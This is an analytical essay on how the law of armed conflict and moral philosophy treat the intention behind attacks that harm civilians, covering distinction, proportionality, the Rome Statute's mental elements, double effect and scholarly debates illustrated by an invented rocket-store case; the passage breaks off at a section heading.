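# The collateral damage rules in the law of armed conflict: judging attacks by what they aim at

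## The two rules on civilian harm and the part intention plays in them

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that limit how states and armed groups may fight. Two of its rules govern most attacks that kill civilians. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker can expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage he anticipates. Harm to civilians from an attack aimed at something else is called incidental harm, better known as collateral damage.

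The rule of distinction forbids aiming at even a single civilian, however large the military gain. The rule of proportionality lets an attacker go ahead with an attack he knows will kill civilians, provided the expected deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage he expects. Two pilots can therefore do identical damage and kill the same number of people, and one may be a war criminal while the other has broken no rule, because they were trying to hit different things.

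### The rules in Additional Protocol I

States adopted Additional Protocol I in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The basic rule, in Article 48, is that the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51(2) prohibits making the civilian population or individual civilians "the object of attack". It also prohibits acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, so the same rules apply to a garrison returning fire as to a bomber crew.

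A civilian is, roughly, anyone outside the armed forces. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

For objects, Article 52(2) sets a two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use ("purpose" means its planned use). Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Guide to Humanitarian Law calls these conditions cumulative, so an object that meets only one is not a military objective. A bridge that carried tanks last month but carries nothing now may well fail this test. If there is doubt about whether a house, a school or a place of worship is in military use, Article 52(3) adds a presumption that it is not.

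Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks and lists three kinds. The first is an attack not directed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a town in general. The second uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and the third uses one whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 51(5) gives two further examples. One is bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target. The other is an attack that breaks the proportionality rule, which is set out in Article 51(5)(b).

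The Protocol's proportionality rule prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or some combination of these, where the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* distinguishes objective proportionality, which judges an act by its actual effects, from subjective proportionality, which judges it by its likely effects given the evidence available to the agent at the time. The Protocol's wording is subjective in this sense. If a strike kills thirty people whom no reasonable planner could have known about, those deaths alone do not make it disproportionate. A strike that kills nobody may still have been disproportionate when the commander ordered it, if the expected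 harm was excessive.

Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians whose safety the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Most of these duties depend on what is feasible, but the prohibition on disproportionate attacks is absolute, as the ICRC (2020) puts it in a written submission on these rules. An attacker who has taken every feasible precaution and still expects excessive harm may not attack.

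The rules differ in how they treat intention. The ban on terror covers acts whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. Article 54 forbids destroying food and water supplies for the specific purpose of denying them to civilians or to the enemy, "whatever the motive", so the attacker's reasons for wanting to deny them are irrelevant. Article 35 forbids methods of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. The proportionality rule does not mention purpose, so a commander who aims only at the enemy's guns and sincerely regrets every civilian death can still breach it.

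### Who has to obey

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Several of these states have fought air campaigns that are among the most closely studied.

States outside the Protocol are still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states that regard the practice as binding. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the ICRC's study of custom, concluded that state practice establishes proportionality as a customary rule in both wars between states and civil wars, and they worded the rule as the Protocol does. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a Chatham House research paper, reports that nobody has disputed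 that proportionality is custom. Some lawyers argue that the customary rule is wider than the treaty's and also protects people other than civilians, such as wounded soldiers. Some states outside the Protocol do not accept that a disproportionate attack is also "indiscriminate", but this disagreement is more about how to classify such attacks than about whether they are prohibited.

The US Army's 1956 field manual, which Hurka quotes, used wording close to that of the treaty the United States later declined to ratify. Under the manual, incidental loss of life and damage to property "must not be excessive" in relation to the military advantage.

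Customary law matters most in civil wars. Additional Protocol I covers international conflicts, and Gillard points out that neither Additional Protocol II, its counterpart for civil wars, nor the article on civil wars common to the four Geneva Conventions contains a proportionality rule. The customary rule does apply in civil wars, and in the ICRC's view it binds armed groups as well as governments.

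### The matching crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes individuals punishable for some breaches of these rules. In wars between states, Article 8(2)(b)(i) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against the civilian population or individual civilians taking no direct part in hostilities. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers excessive incidental harm. *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(iv)* (Dahl, 2017), a lecture by Norway's former Judge Advocate General, introduces the subject as what soldiers call collateral damage. The crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv) resembles the Protocol's rule, but the Statute's drafters narrowed it in almost every phrase.

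| | Protocol, Article 51(5)(b) | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | A party to the conflict | An individual person |
| Foresight of harm | The attack "may be expected to cause" it | The person attacks "in the knowledge" that it "will cause" it |
| Threshold | "Excessive" | "Clearly excessive" |
| Advantage to weigh | "Concrete and direct" | "Concrete and direct overall" |
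| Harm that counts | Civilians and civilian objects | The same, plus widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment |
| Civil wars | The same rule binds as custom | No matching crime |

The crime's definition adds the word "clearly", so some attacks are excessive, and therefore unlawful, without being criminal. It also adds "overall", which lets a defendant point to gains beyond the immediate target. Only the reference to the environment makes the offence broader than the rule. Gillard warns against reading the crime's limits into the rule, and under Article 10 of the Statute they have no such effect on the rest of international law.

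The last row matters in practice because the Statute's list of crimes for civil wars, in its 2021 edition, repeats the crime of directing attacks against civilians but contains no crime of excessive incidental harm. A prosecutor who thinks that a government bombed a rebel-held suburb with gross disregard for its inhabitants cannot charge the disproportionate harm as a crime in itself. The main charge available is attacking civilians, which requires proof that the attack was aimed at them. The ICC's judges cannot extend that crime to cover excessive incidental harm, because Article 22 forbids extending a definition by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

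The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) lists the facts a prosecutor must prove for each offence. For attacking civilians in a civil war, the list under *Article 8 (2) (e)* requires that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians, and, as a separate element, that he intended civilians to be its object. Judges may infer intent and knowledge from the facts and circumstances, so a confession is not necessary.

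### Breaking the law without committing a crime

Because the crimes require mental elements that the rules on precautions and proportionality lack, a state can breach international law through an attack for which no court could convict anyone. Suppose an air force bombs a lorry that its analysts thought was carrying ammunition, but the lorry was taking water to a village. If the analysts could feasibly have checked and did not, the state has breached Article 57. Nobody in the chain of command intended civilians to be the object of the attack, so nobody has committed the crime of attacking them. Article 32 of the Rome Statute gives the same result, because a mistake of fact excuses an accused person when it negates the mental element of the crime.

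The proportionality rule leaves a similar gap. Gillard reads "expected" harm as harm that was reasonably foreseeable. A commander might anticipate three deaths because his staff overlooked a school timetable, when a competent staff would have anticipated thirty. His state may have had no right to launch the attack, but he has not committed the crime, which requires knowing that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm.

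Individual criminal responsibility and state responsibility are also decided separately. The ICC tries only natural persons, and Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute leaves the responsibility of states unaffected, so an acquittal does not clear the state. The rule of distinction is harder to divide between the two, because its terms "direct" and "object of attack" describe an aim even when no individual is on trial.

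### Double effect and where the law departs from it

The rules have a well-known relative in moral philosophy. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that a person may sometimes cause as a foreseen side effect a harm that he may not intend as an end or as a means. Hurka gives the usual pair of examples: a bomber who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy intends their deaths as a means, while one who destroys an arms factory, knowing that people nearby will die, only foresees them. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Collateral Damage and Innocent Bystanders in War* (2023) that proportionality in war probably derives from this doctrine. Its exact elements are in dispute. In his version an act with bad consequences is permissible if four conditions hold:

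1. the act is directed at achieving a moral good;
2. the agent intends solely that good;
3. the bad consequence is not a means to the good;
4. the good effects outweigh the bad ones.

The first condition corresponds only loosely to the requirement that an attack be directed at a military objective, because Article 52(2) requires a definite military advantage rather than a moral good. An aggressor's pilot who destroys the defender's ammunition satisfies the article as fully as a defending pilot who destroys the aggressor's. Hurka notes that just war theory usually separates the justice of a war from the conduct of the fighting, and the law does the same.

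The requirement to intend solely the good has its nearest counterpart in Article 51(2), which is less strict. A gunner who shells an enemy battery and is privately glad that the blast will also kill villagers he hates may not intend solely the good, but the battery can still be the object of his attack. The ban on terror is also less strict, since it covers only violence whose *primary* purpose is terror.

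Doctrine and law both prohibit harming civilians as a means to an end. An attacker who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale has made them the object of his attack, even if he would have much preferred to win some other way. Article 51(2) forbids this without exception, and under Article 57(5) the duty of precaution cannot be read as permitting it.

The doctrine fits the law worst in its requirement to weigh good against bad, although that requirement resembles the proportionality rule. Trumbull objects that military advantage is only a way of promoting some further good, so the doctrine would require an attacker to weigh civilian lives against the moral worth of winning the war, which the law excludes from the assessment of an attack. The law also gives five children the same weight as five munitions workers, though in Trumbull's view the workers may have forfeited some of their moral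 protection by contributing to an unjust war. The thresholds differ too, because harm can be somewhat greater than the good achieved without being "excessive" in relation to it. Hurka draws out this difference in comparing formulas for the resort to war.

The law is stricter than the four conditions in one respect, because Article 57 requires the agent to look for a less harmful way of getting the same result and none of the conditions does. The article is closer to what Hurka calls the necessity condition of just war theory, which in its comparative form judges a tactic against less harmful alternatives.

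Showing that an attack is lawful therefore does not show that it is morally permissible, even for someone who accepts double effect. Trumbull rejects double effect. He thinks that whether an act is permissible depends on objective facts, not the agent's intentions, and that the line between intended and foreseen harm is artificial. He would still keep the legal rule. Soldiers cannot tell innocent civilians from culpable ones, and he predicts that armies would respond to a ban on all foreseeable civilian harm by ignoring it or pressing for a narrower definition of "civilian". He therefore accepts some incidental harm in order to keep a clear rule that protects everyone outside the armed forces from direct attack. His argument rests on a prediction about how states behave, which he supports with the great wars of the twentieth century, when states often treated whole populations as contributors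 to the enemy's effort and therefore as targets. The argument gives a reason for the law to distinguish aiming at harm from foreseeing it, even if philosophers abandon the distinction.

### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Lawyers grade the states of mind in which a person may bring about a harm, and three grades matter here.

Someone acts with *purpose* when he acts to bring about a result. Lawyers also call this direct intent. A man who sets fire to a rival's shop to drive the rival out of business acts with the purpose of burning the shop.

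A person acts with *knowledge* of a result when he is practically certain it will follow but does not act in order to bring it about. For example, a shopkeeper burns down his own shop for the insurance money, sure that the fire will destroy the tenant's flat upstairs. He would be pleased if the flat survived, and his plan would work just as well. This state of mind is also called oblique or indirect intent.

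*Recklessness* is consciously taking an unjustified risk. For example, a gardener is reckless if he notices that the wind is blowing towards his neighbour's wooden shed but lights a bonfire anyway to save a trip to the tip. He doesn't want the shed to burn, and he isn't sure that it will. The nearest concept in civil-law countries is *dolus eventualis*.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, which applies unless another provision displaces it, defines "intent" to cover both purpose and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he "means to cause" it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The article does not mention recklessness, and lawyers dispute whether it can ever suffice for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who orders a proportionate strike, certain that two civilians will die, intends their deaths in the Article 30 sense, but the strike is lawful.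 Whether he also intended civilians to be the *object* of his attack must therefore be a separate question, because otherwise every lawful strike that was certain to kill civilians would be a war crime.

### The rocket store

The rest of the discussion uses an invented case. An armed force has stored rockets under a block of flats where civilians live. An officer on the opposing side has two ways to attack the rockets.

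| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon and time | Large bomb, at night | Small bomb, by day |
| Chance of destroying the rockets | 95% | 80% |
| Expected civilian deaths | 8 | 1 |

Expected deaths are an average over the possible outcomes. One expected death might mean that a single resident is almost sure to die, or that there is an equal chance of no deaths and two deaths. The officer can be practically certain that choosing A will kill somebody, while choosing B may only risk it.

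The rockets are a military objective, and the basement that holds them becomes one through its use. Whoever put them there may have broken the law too, since Article 58 of the Protocol obliges each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and Article 51(7) forbids using civilians as a shield. Under Article 51(8), the officer still owes the residents the same duties, including precautions, even if the other side broke the law. He has to give their deaths full weight and consider whether a 15-percentage-point higher chance of success can justify seven more expected deaths.

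Suppose two officers both choose A. The first wants to destroy the rockets and would be relieved to find the flats empty. The second wants to kill the residents so that other neighbourhoods will refuse to house rockets, and an empty building would defeat his purpose. They drop the same bomb at the same hour with the same forecast. The second officer has acted unlawfully whatever the figures in the table, because he made civilians the object of his attack. Whether the first officer also acted unlawfully depends on those figures and the available alternative.

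Judging either officer involves four questions, taken in order. The first is what the attack was aimed at, because if it was the residents, the size of the military advantage is irrelevant. The second is whether the officer's state of mind about the deaths amounts to the intent that a crime requires. The third is whether the harm he should have expected was excessive for the military advantage he anticipated. The fourth is how an investigator or a judge, working later from orders, recordings and rubble, can establish the attack's aim when the officer has a strong incentive to say it was the rockets.

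## Deciding what an attack is aimed at

Any rule that forbids intending a harm but sometimes allows causing it faces what philosophers call the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely tied to what an agent intends that it counts as intended too. Lichtenberg (1994), in *War, Innocence, and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a pair of surgical cases that Catholic writers often use. One surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, knowing that the fetus will die. Another crushes the skull of a fetus to save a woman who would otherwise die in childbirth. On the traditional view, the first surgeon only foresees the death, while the second intends it. Critics reply that the second surgeon could say he intended only to crush the skull, and that the death was a by-product.

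The excuse sounds like a trick, but it is hard to explain why in a way that also settles other cases. The philosopher Antony Duff, whose view appears in Gould's *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, thinks it is logically impossible to intend to decapitate a living person without intending his death. This argument is harder to apply to bombing, because people sometimes survive when a building collapses. An attacker can therefore say without absurdity that he meant to bring down the flats and not to kill the people in them.

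Suppose the officer who bombed the rocket store to frighten other neighbourhoods says he was aiming at the flats and not at the residents, since rubble would have frightened those neighbourhoods just as well. A lawyer does not have to work out whether this is true, because aiming at the flats would also be unlawful. The rule of distinction protects civilian objects as well as civilians, and flats where people live are civilian objects.

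Lawyers avoid the closeness problem here by asking what the target was before asking what the attacker wanted. If the target he chose was not a military objective, the attack was unlawful, whatever he hoped to achieve. If it was a military objective, his aim also matters, because he may still have been trying to kill the civilians around it.

The officer has a better answer than the one about rubble, which is that he was aiming at the rockets, a military objective. How far this helps him depends on how much of the building counts as the target. Aurel Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (2025), treats a high-rise as a single object, because a flat on the top floor "does not stay up in the air on its own". The people inside are not part of the building, so their deaths would still count as civilian harm, but the loss of the homes would not. Luigi Daniele, an Italian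 professor of international law, rejects this view in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part II* (2026), arguing that a whole skyscraper does not become a military objective because fighters use a single flat. If he is right, the flats above the rockets are still civilian objects, and an officer who picks a bomb in order to flatten the block will struggle to argue that he attacked only the basement.

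### Aim rather than outcome

When the ICC tried Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, the judges explained that "directing" an attack means selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack. That decision comes before any harm, so a soldier who throws a grenade at a civilian has attacked a civilian even if the grenade hurts nobody. An attack on what the attacker believed to be a military objective does not become indiscriminate merely because the target turns out to be civilian, according to the Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of "Incidental" Civilian Harm* (2025), a short version of Sari's argument. The test therefore applies to the target as the attacker understood it, although he must still do what is feasible to check.

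Lawyers could have based the rule on outcomes instead, and for a time it was unclear whether they had. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, drafted by a commission of jurists in 1923, prohibited "indiscriminate bombardment" of civilians without making clear whether this included harm to people living near a genuine target. If any harm to civilians makes an attack indiscriminate, Sari explains, armies can hardly fight near towns, and their enemies have good reason to hide in them. A British defence committee dismissed that reading in 1938 as "clearly impracticable". An outcome test would also fail to prohibit an attack by a bomber who aims at a crowd but hits an empty field.

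A test based on aim has the opposite weakness, because attackers can lie about their aim and inaccurate bombing of real military targets may do as much damage as random bombing. The Protocol's drafters kept aim as the test, but the bans on weapons that cannot be aimed and on excessive harm apply regardless of the attacker's stated aim.

### Power stations and other shared targets

A power station that supplies both an army and a city is the standard example of a dual-use object. The Protocol has no separate category for these objects. If the station runs the army's radar and railways, and cutting the supply now would bring a definite advantage, it is a military objective even if most of its output goes to homes. If the army has its own generators and the loss would barely affect it, the station is a civilian object. Attackers have to judge each station individually, and its status can change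 during a war.

Once a power station qualifies as a military objective, the attack's effects on the city are judged under the proportionality rule. The most serious effects may come later and elsewhere, as when a hospital loses power or water pumps stop. In 2024 the ICRC warned, in a passage that Sari quotes, against readings of the rule that exclude such long-term effects from "incidental harm". A commander might also attack a station that supplies the army, but do so in order to make the city freeze. The station still qualifies as a military objective, so a judge would have to ask what he was trying to achieve.

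Prosecutors can reduce their dependence on that question by alleging both the crime of directing attacks at civilian objects and that of causing excessive incidental harm. The ICC's arrest warrants over missile strikes on Ukraine's power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023 allege both. The court issued the warrants in March and June 2024 for four senior Russian figures: the air force commander Sergei Kobylash, the naval commander Viktor Sokolov, the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov.

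Incidental harm is harm from an attack aimed at something else, so the judges kept the two charges consistent by applying them to different installations. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. For any installation that might have been a military objective at the time, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove that every substation was civilian, or that the commanders wanted civilians to suffer from strikes on those that were not. Reasonable grounds are enough for a warrant, but a conviction requires much stronger proof.

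### Morale and terror

In 1914 the British army's manual of military law treated bombarding private and public buildings to destroy them as lawful, because it was a way to impress on the local authorities "the advisability of surrender". The Protocol prohibits this. Homes and shops make no effective contribution to military action merely because the people who use them might lose heart. A planner who bombs them to break civilian morale has chosen an unlawful target, even if he is right that the bombing would shorten the war. An attack on a barracks does not become unlawful because it also lowers public morale.

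The separate ban on terror depends on the attacker's primary purpose. Sari reports from the drafting records that the states negotiating the Protocol did not mean to prohibit acts of war that had another primary object and caused terror only incidentally. Almost any air raid frightens the people below, so without the word "primary" the ban might have covered nearly all bombing.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up to try crimes from the wars of the 1990s, applied the ban in cases about the siege of Sarajevo. Daniele explains that its judges required a primary purpose of terrorising civilians, but held that the violence could include indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks as well as direct attacks on civilians. So a gunner can commit the crime while shelling real military positions, if he accepts excessive civilian harm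 and fires mainly to spread fear. Prosecutors do not need to prove this purpose for the ordinary crime of attacking civilians.

### More than one aim

Under the ordinary rule, a lawful aim does not excuse an unlawful one. Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, stood trial at the ICC over a 2003 attack on Bogoro, a village in eastern Congo where enemy fighters had a position. In 2014 the judges found that the attackers had directed the operation at both the military objectives and the villagers. They could identify both aims because the operation consisted of many separate acts. Killing women and children with machetes, for example, did nothing to help the attackers defeat the enemy fighters. But where attackers had used force against a group that contained both fighters and civilians, the judges could not tell whether they had meant to hit the civilians.

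Judges have even less to separate when an attack consists of a single bomb. The best-known example is NATO's bombing of the Serbian state television building in Belgrade on 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, which killed about sixteen people. NATO gave two kinds of reason for the strike, that the broadcaster's equipment was part of the network that carried military communications and that the station produced propaganda for Slobodan Milošević's government.

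The ICTY prosecutor's committee reviewing the bombing campaign considered these reasons separately in its 2000 report. It considered the building a military objective if it was part of the military communications network. The committee was much more doubtful about propaganda. It thought a station might become a lawful target by inciting atrocities, but not merely by building support for a war. It concluded that NATO had mainly wanted to disable the command network and that stopping the propaganda was a complementary aim. It considered the death toll high but not clearly disproportionate, and recommended against an investigation.

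This approach lets an attacker have a doubtful secondary reason as long as the target qualifies on other grounds. But the evidence that the station qualified was thin. The committee relied heavily on NATO's own public statements, and the station was back on the air within hours, which casts doubt on how much military advantage the strike could have brought. The case did not depend on whether NATO wanted to kill the staff. Someone who bombed a television station only to silence it would have attacked a civilian object, even if he wished nobody there any harm.

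### When harm counts as incidental

The proportionality rule applies only to incidental harm, so applying it requires a way to tell which harm is incidental. Daniele (2024), in *Incidentality of the civilian harm in international humanitarian law*, argued that many writers had stretched the term to cover harm that was plainly the main expected result of an attack. In his view, civilian harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of the attack. His main example is very like the rocket store: an attacker bombs a high-rise full of civilians because an enemy unit is in the basement. He explains in *A rejoinder to the incidental civilian harm debate, part I* (2026) that he had in mind Israel's destruction of residential towers in Gaza, and that in such cases the tower and its residents are together the object of attack. He therefore regards the bombing as an indiscriminate attack, which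 no military advantage could justify.

Sari, of the University of Exeter, replied that harm is incidental if it is an undesired consequence of an attack on a military objective, however large it is. He argues that "lesser" could mean that the harm matters less than the military advantage. But harm that the advantage outweighs can never be excessive, so the proportionality test would be redundant because every attack that reached it would pass. "Lesser" could also mean that the attack affects fewer civilians and civilian objects than military targets. On that reading, a soldier who fires a rocket-propelled grenade at one armoured vehicle and breaks one streetlight has launched an indiscriminate attack.

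Sari also objects to the idea that incidental harm must be indirect. If a helicopter fires on a military vehicle driven by an enemy soldier, and a civilian is in the passenger seat, the same rounds may hit both people at once. Lawyers nonetheless treat the passenger's death as incidental. In the rocket store example, some residents might die when the bomb comes through their ceiling, and others when the rockets explode beneath them. If only indirect harm were incidental, the rule that protects each resident would depend on which explosion killed him.

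A strict numerical version of Daniele's thesis would rule out both of the officer's options. On Sari's reading, the thesis requires the number of civilians to be lower than the number of targets. There is only one target, the rocket store, and Option A is expected to kill eight civilians and Option B one. Daniele says he does not hold this version. He asks whether the expected civilian harm is so extensive that the lawful target is only a "fig leaf", and whether the attacker could have gained a similar advantage by less harmful means. He also withdraws an argument based on the ban on area bombardment, conceding that the ban's words "similar concentration" compare places with towns, not numbers of civilians with numbers of targets. But he still asks why levelling a skyscraper with a few military flats in it should be treated differently from carpet-bombing a town.

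Under this revised version, striking a tower with hundreds of residents to destroy three rockets stored beneath them is probably an attack on the residents. A strike expected to kill eight people and destroy a large stock of rockets probably is not, although the officer would have to explain why he did not choose Option B. Daniele admits that the line between the two kinds of case needs further work.

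In *What We Are Really Arguing About*, Sari (2026) would apply the proportionality test to both options, provided the officer was aiming at the rockets. Sari does not think the officer's word is enough to establish this, and he considers precautions taken to spare the residents the best evidence. If the officer did everything feasible to spare them, he was not trying to kill them. Doing less does not prove that he was, since he may have been careless. Even then, Sari would classify the attack as indiscriminate if the officer failed to use a feasible, less harmful method, though this is his own proposal and not settled law. It is debatable whether Option B counts as such a method, since it is less likely to destroy the rockets.

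By July 2026 the two men disagreed less than their tone suggested. Sari had accepted that "fortuitous" was a poor word for harm that planners calculate in advance, and had written that the strike on the tower would almost certainly be unlawful because of the excessive harm and lack of precautions. Both accept that an enormous civilian toll can be evidence that an attacker was aiming at civilians, as the ICTY's judges had said in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. They disagree about whether the toll alone can prove it.

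Sari's reading of the treaty is more convincing. The Protocol already has a rule against too much incidental harm, and it is hard to see why its drafters would have put a stricter limit in the word "incidental". But Daniele's concern matters in practice, because Sari's reading could allow an attacker to lawfully kill a very large number of people if the target is valuable enough. And in civil wars, an ICC prosecutor has no alternative charge of causing excessive incidental harm.

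### Kamm's counterfactual test

Sari's definition depends on whether the attacker desired the harm, but desire doesn't reliably show what an attack is aimed at. A gunner can be glad about deaths he did nothing to bring about. Someone who bombs a city to break its morale may not want the deaths for their own sake. Lichtenberg cites the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's observation that such a bomber would be quite content if morale collapsed and everybody lived. He differs from a bomber targeting a munitions factory because his plan depends on the deaths.

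It therefore seems natural to ask whether each bomber would still have attacked if no civilians were going to die. Bennett noticed that this question has more than one meaning, and that the answer depends on which one is intended.

| Suppose no civilians would die, and | Bomber attacking a factory | Bomber attacking morale |
|---|---|---|
| everything else stays the same | Goes ahead, since the factory is still destroyed | Goes ahead, since morale still collapses |
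| everything causally tied to the deaths changes too, before or after | Calls it off, since the factory survives | Calls it off, since morale holds |
| only what the deaths would have caused changes too | Goes ahead, since the factory is still destroyed | Calls it off, since morale holds |

Only the last version distinguishes the two bombers. In *Intention and Genocide*, Frances Kamm (2025) makes this kind of question more exact. She asks whether the absence of the harm would give the attacker *any reason* not to attack, or to switch to another attack that did cause the harm. If so, he intended the harm; otherwise he merely foresaw it, even if he was certain it would happen.

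The wording of the test matters when an attacker has several aims. An officer might want to destroy the rockets and also want the residents dead. If he learned that the flats were empty, he might well bomb anyway, because the rockets would be reason enough. If the test were only whether he would still have attacked, he would be cleared of intending the deaths. On Kamm's test he intended them, because learning that the flats were empty would have removed one of his reasons for attacking.

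Kamm applies the test to genocide, which the Genocide Convention defines by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". A government accused of genocide may reply that the deaths resulted from its military strategy. Kamm answers that the same act can have both a military aim and a genocidal one. Suppose a state replaces a strategy that would spare an ethnic group with one that destroys part of it and is no more effective militarily. The switch shows that destroying the group was among the state's aims. Investigators could look for a series of such choices, or for records of meetings where someone argued against an operation because it was unlikely to destroy the group. Without such records the test is much harder to apply, because outsiders seldom learn about reasons that failed to change a decision.

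Kamm also describes a case in which her test gives the wrong answer. An air force bombs a munitions factory, and the bombing kills civilians nearby. The enemy could easily rebuild the factory, but the community is too grief-stricken to do it. Without the deaths the bombing would have been pointless, and the air force would have called it off. The test therefore implies that the air force intended the deaths, but Kamm thinks it did not. In her view, it bombed *because* civilians would die, but not *in order to* make them die. She compares this to someone who decides to go on living because he will not be in pain. He would not go on if he were going to be in pain, but avoiding pain is not his purpose in living.

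To separate the two, she also asks us to suppose that the factory is destroyed and the civilians unexpectedly survive. Would the attackers then do something extra to kill them if it were easy, risk-free and impossible to detect? If not, the deaths were not part of their aim.

This extra question works well for an officer who wants the residents dead and would send the bombers back. It is less reliable for someone who would kill from the air as a means to his end but would balk at killing survivors one by one. Kamm's conditions rule out danger and effort as reasons for his refusal, but not squeamishness. Her answer also leaves open whether an attacker who did not intend the deaths may legally count, in the proportionality assessment, a military gain that depends entirely on civilian grief.

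### Whether the attacker's intention should matter

The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Scanlon deny that an attacker's intention can make a bombing permissible or impermissible. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. It would be strange to tell him that the answer depends on his intention, because he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. Gould quotes Scanlon's complaint that nobody has found "a satisfying theoretical explanation" of why the difference between intending and foreseeing harm should matter morally.

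Kamm agrees with them and offers her own case. Soldiers need to set off a bomb to defend their country against unjust attackers, but it will also kill a proportionate number of civilians, who make up a large part of an ethnic group. The soldiers are too lazy to act for defence alone, and set off the bomb only because they want to destroy the group. Kamm argues that setting it off is permissible because the facts that justify it are present, even though the soldiers do not care about them, and that we can still condemn the soldiers. She would revise the Genocide Convention so that it did not criminalise an act done with genocidal intent if other facts justified it.

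The same reasoning would clear the officer who bombs the rocket store to kill its residents, as long as the strike was necessary and the expected deaths were not excessive, even though he violates existing law. Kamm points out, however, that a state which switches to a deadlier strategy with no military benefit also violates the requirement of necessity, so one can condemn the switch without mentioning intent. An attacker who is trying to kill civilians will usually make a similar choice, so the two views differ mainly over strikes that a well-meaning commander could also have ordered.

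Defenders of intention have several replies. Duff holds that what an agent *does* depends partly on the intentions in his action, so on his view the two officers in the rocket-store case do different things with the same bomb. Matthew Hanser, whom Kamm cites, distinguishes whether an act is impermissible from whether the agent acts impermissibly, and holds that intention matters only to the second. Hanser's distinction preserves the ordinary judgment about the wicked officer, but Kamm is asking whether the act is permissible, as is a pilot deciding whether he may drop the bomb.

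Adil Haque, a law professor whose work Kamm discusses, treats intention as part of the rule of distinction. He holds that an attacker who strikes a lawful target may also intend to kill the civilians nearby, and that it may be possible to prove this by showing that the attacker failed to use a more precise weapon or to attack at a better time. Kamm doubts that this would prove it. Following a distinction of Michael Walzer's, she notes that an attacker who takes no precautions may merely lack the intention to spare civilians, perhaps because he hates them, without intending to kill them. Haque gives intention a different role in genocide. He writes that the specific intent to destroy a group does not determine whether conduct is legal or morally permissible, but affects its meaning and the name the law gives it, which is close to Scanlon's position.

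Lichtenberg takes a middle position. She thinks Bennett has shown that the factory bomber and the morale bomber are morally equivalent if each is equally certain to kill the same number of people, because each knowingly chooses a course of action that includes those deaths. But she considers that condition artificial, because someone who wants only to destroy the factory can usually find ways to kill fewer people, and a decent person will look for them, while someone who needs the deaths can't do this. She compares a bomber who merely isn't trying to hurt anyone to a driver who races down a street where children are playing and doesn't care whether he hits them.

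Lichtenberg's point suggests that the most practical reason for the law to care about aim is that it affects what an attacker does next. Gould quotes the philosopher Alison Hills, who says that someone who intends a result monitors her success at achieving it. If the residents move out the day before the strike, the officer aiming at the rockets can go ahead with an easier conscience, while the officer who wants the residents dead has to find out where they went. Thomson's pilot can decide about a single bomb without looking into his own mind. But a commander choosing which of the two officers should plan the next hundred strikes has good reason to ask what each is trying to do.

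## Deciding which state of mind counts as intent

Both officers who choose the large bomb are practically certain that it will kill residents, but only one is trying to kill anybody. The Rome Statute punishes people who "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians. Whether that word covers one officer or both depends on the state of mind a court requires.

If the court requires purpose, it convicts only the officer who wanted the residents dead. If knowing that civilians will die is enough, it convicts both officers. If recklessness is enough, it can also convict people who were not sure they would kill anyone, such as a gunner who shells a farmhouse without finding out who lives there.

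### "Wilfully" in the Protocol

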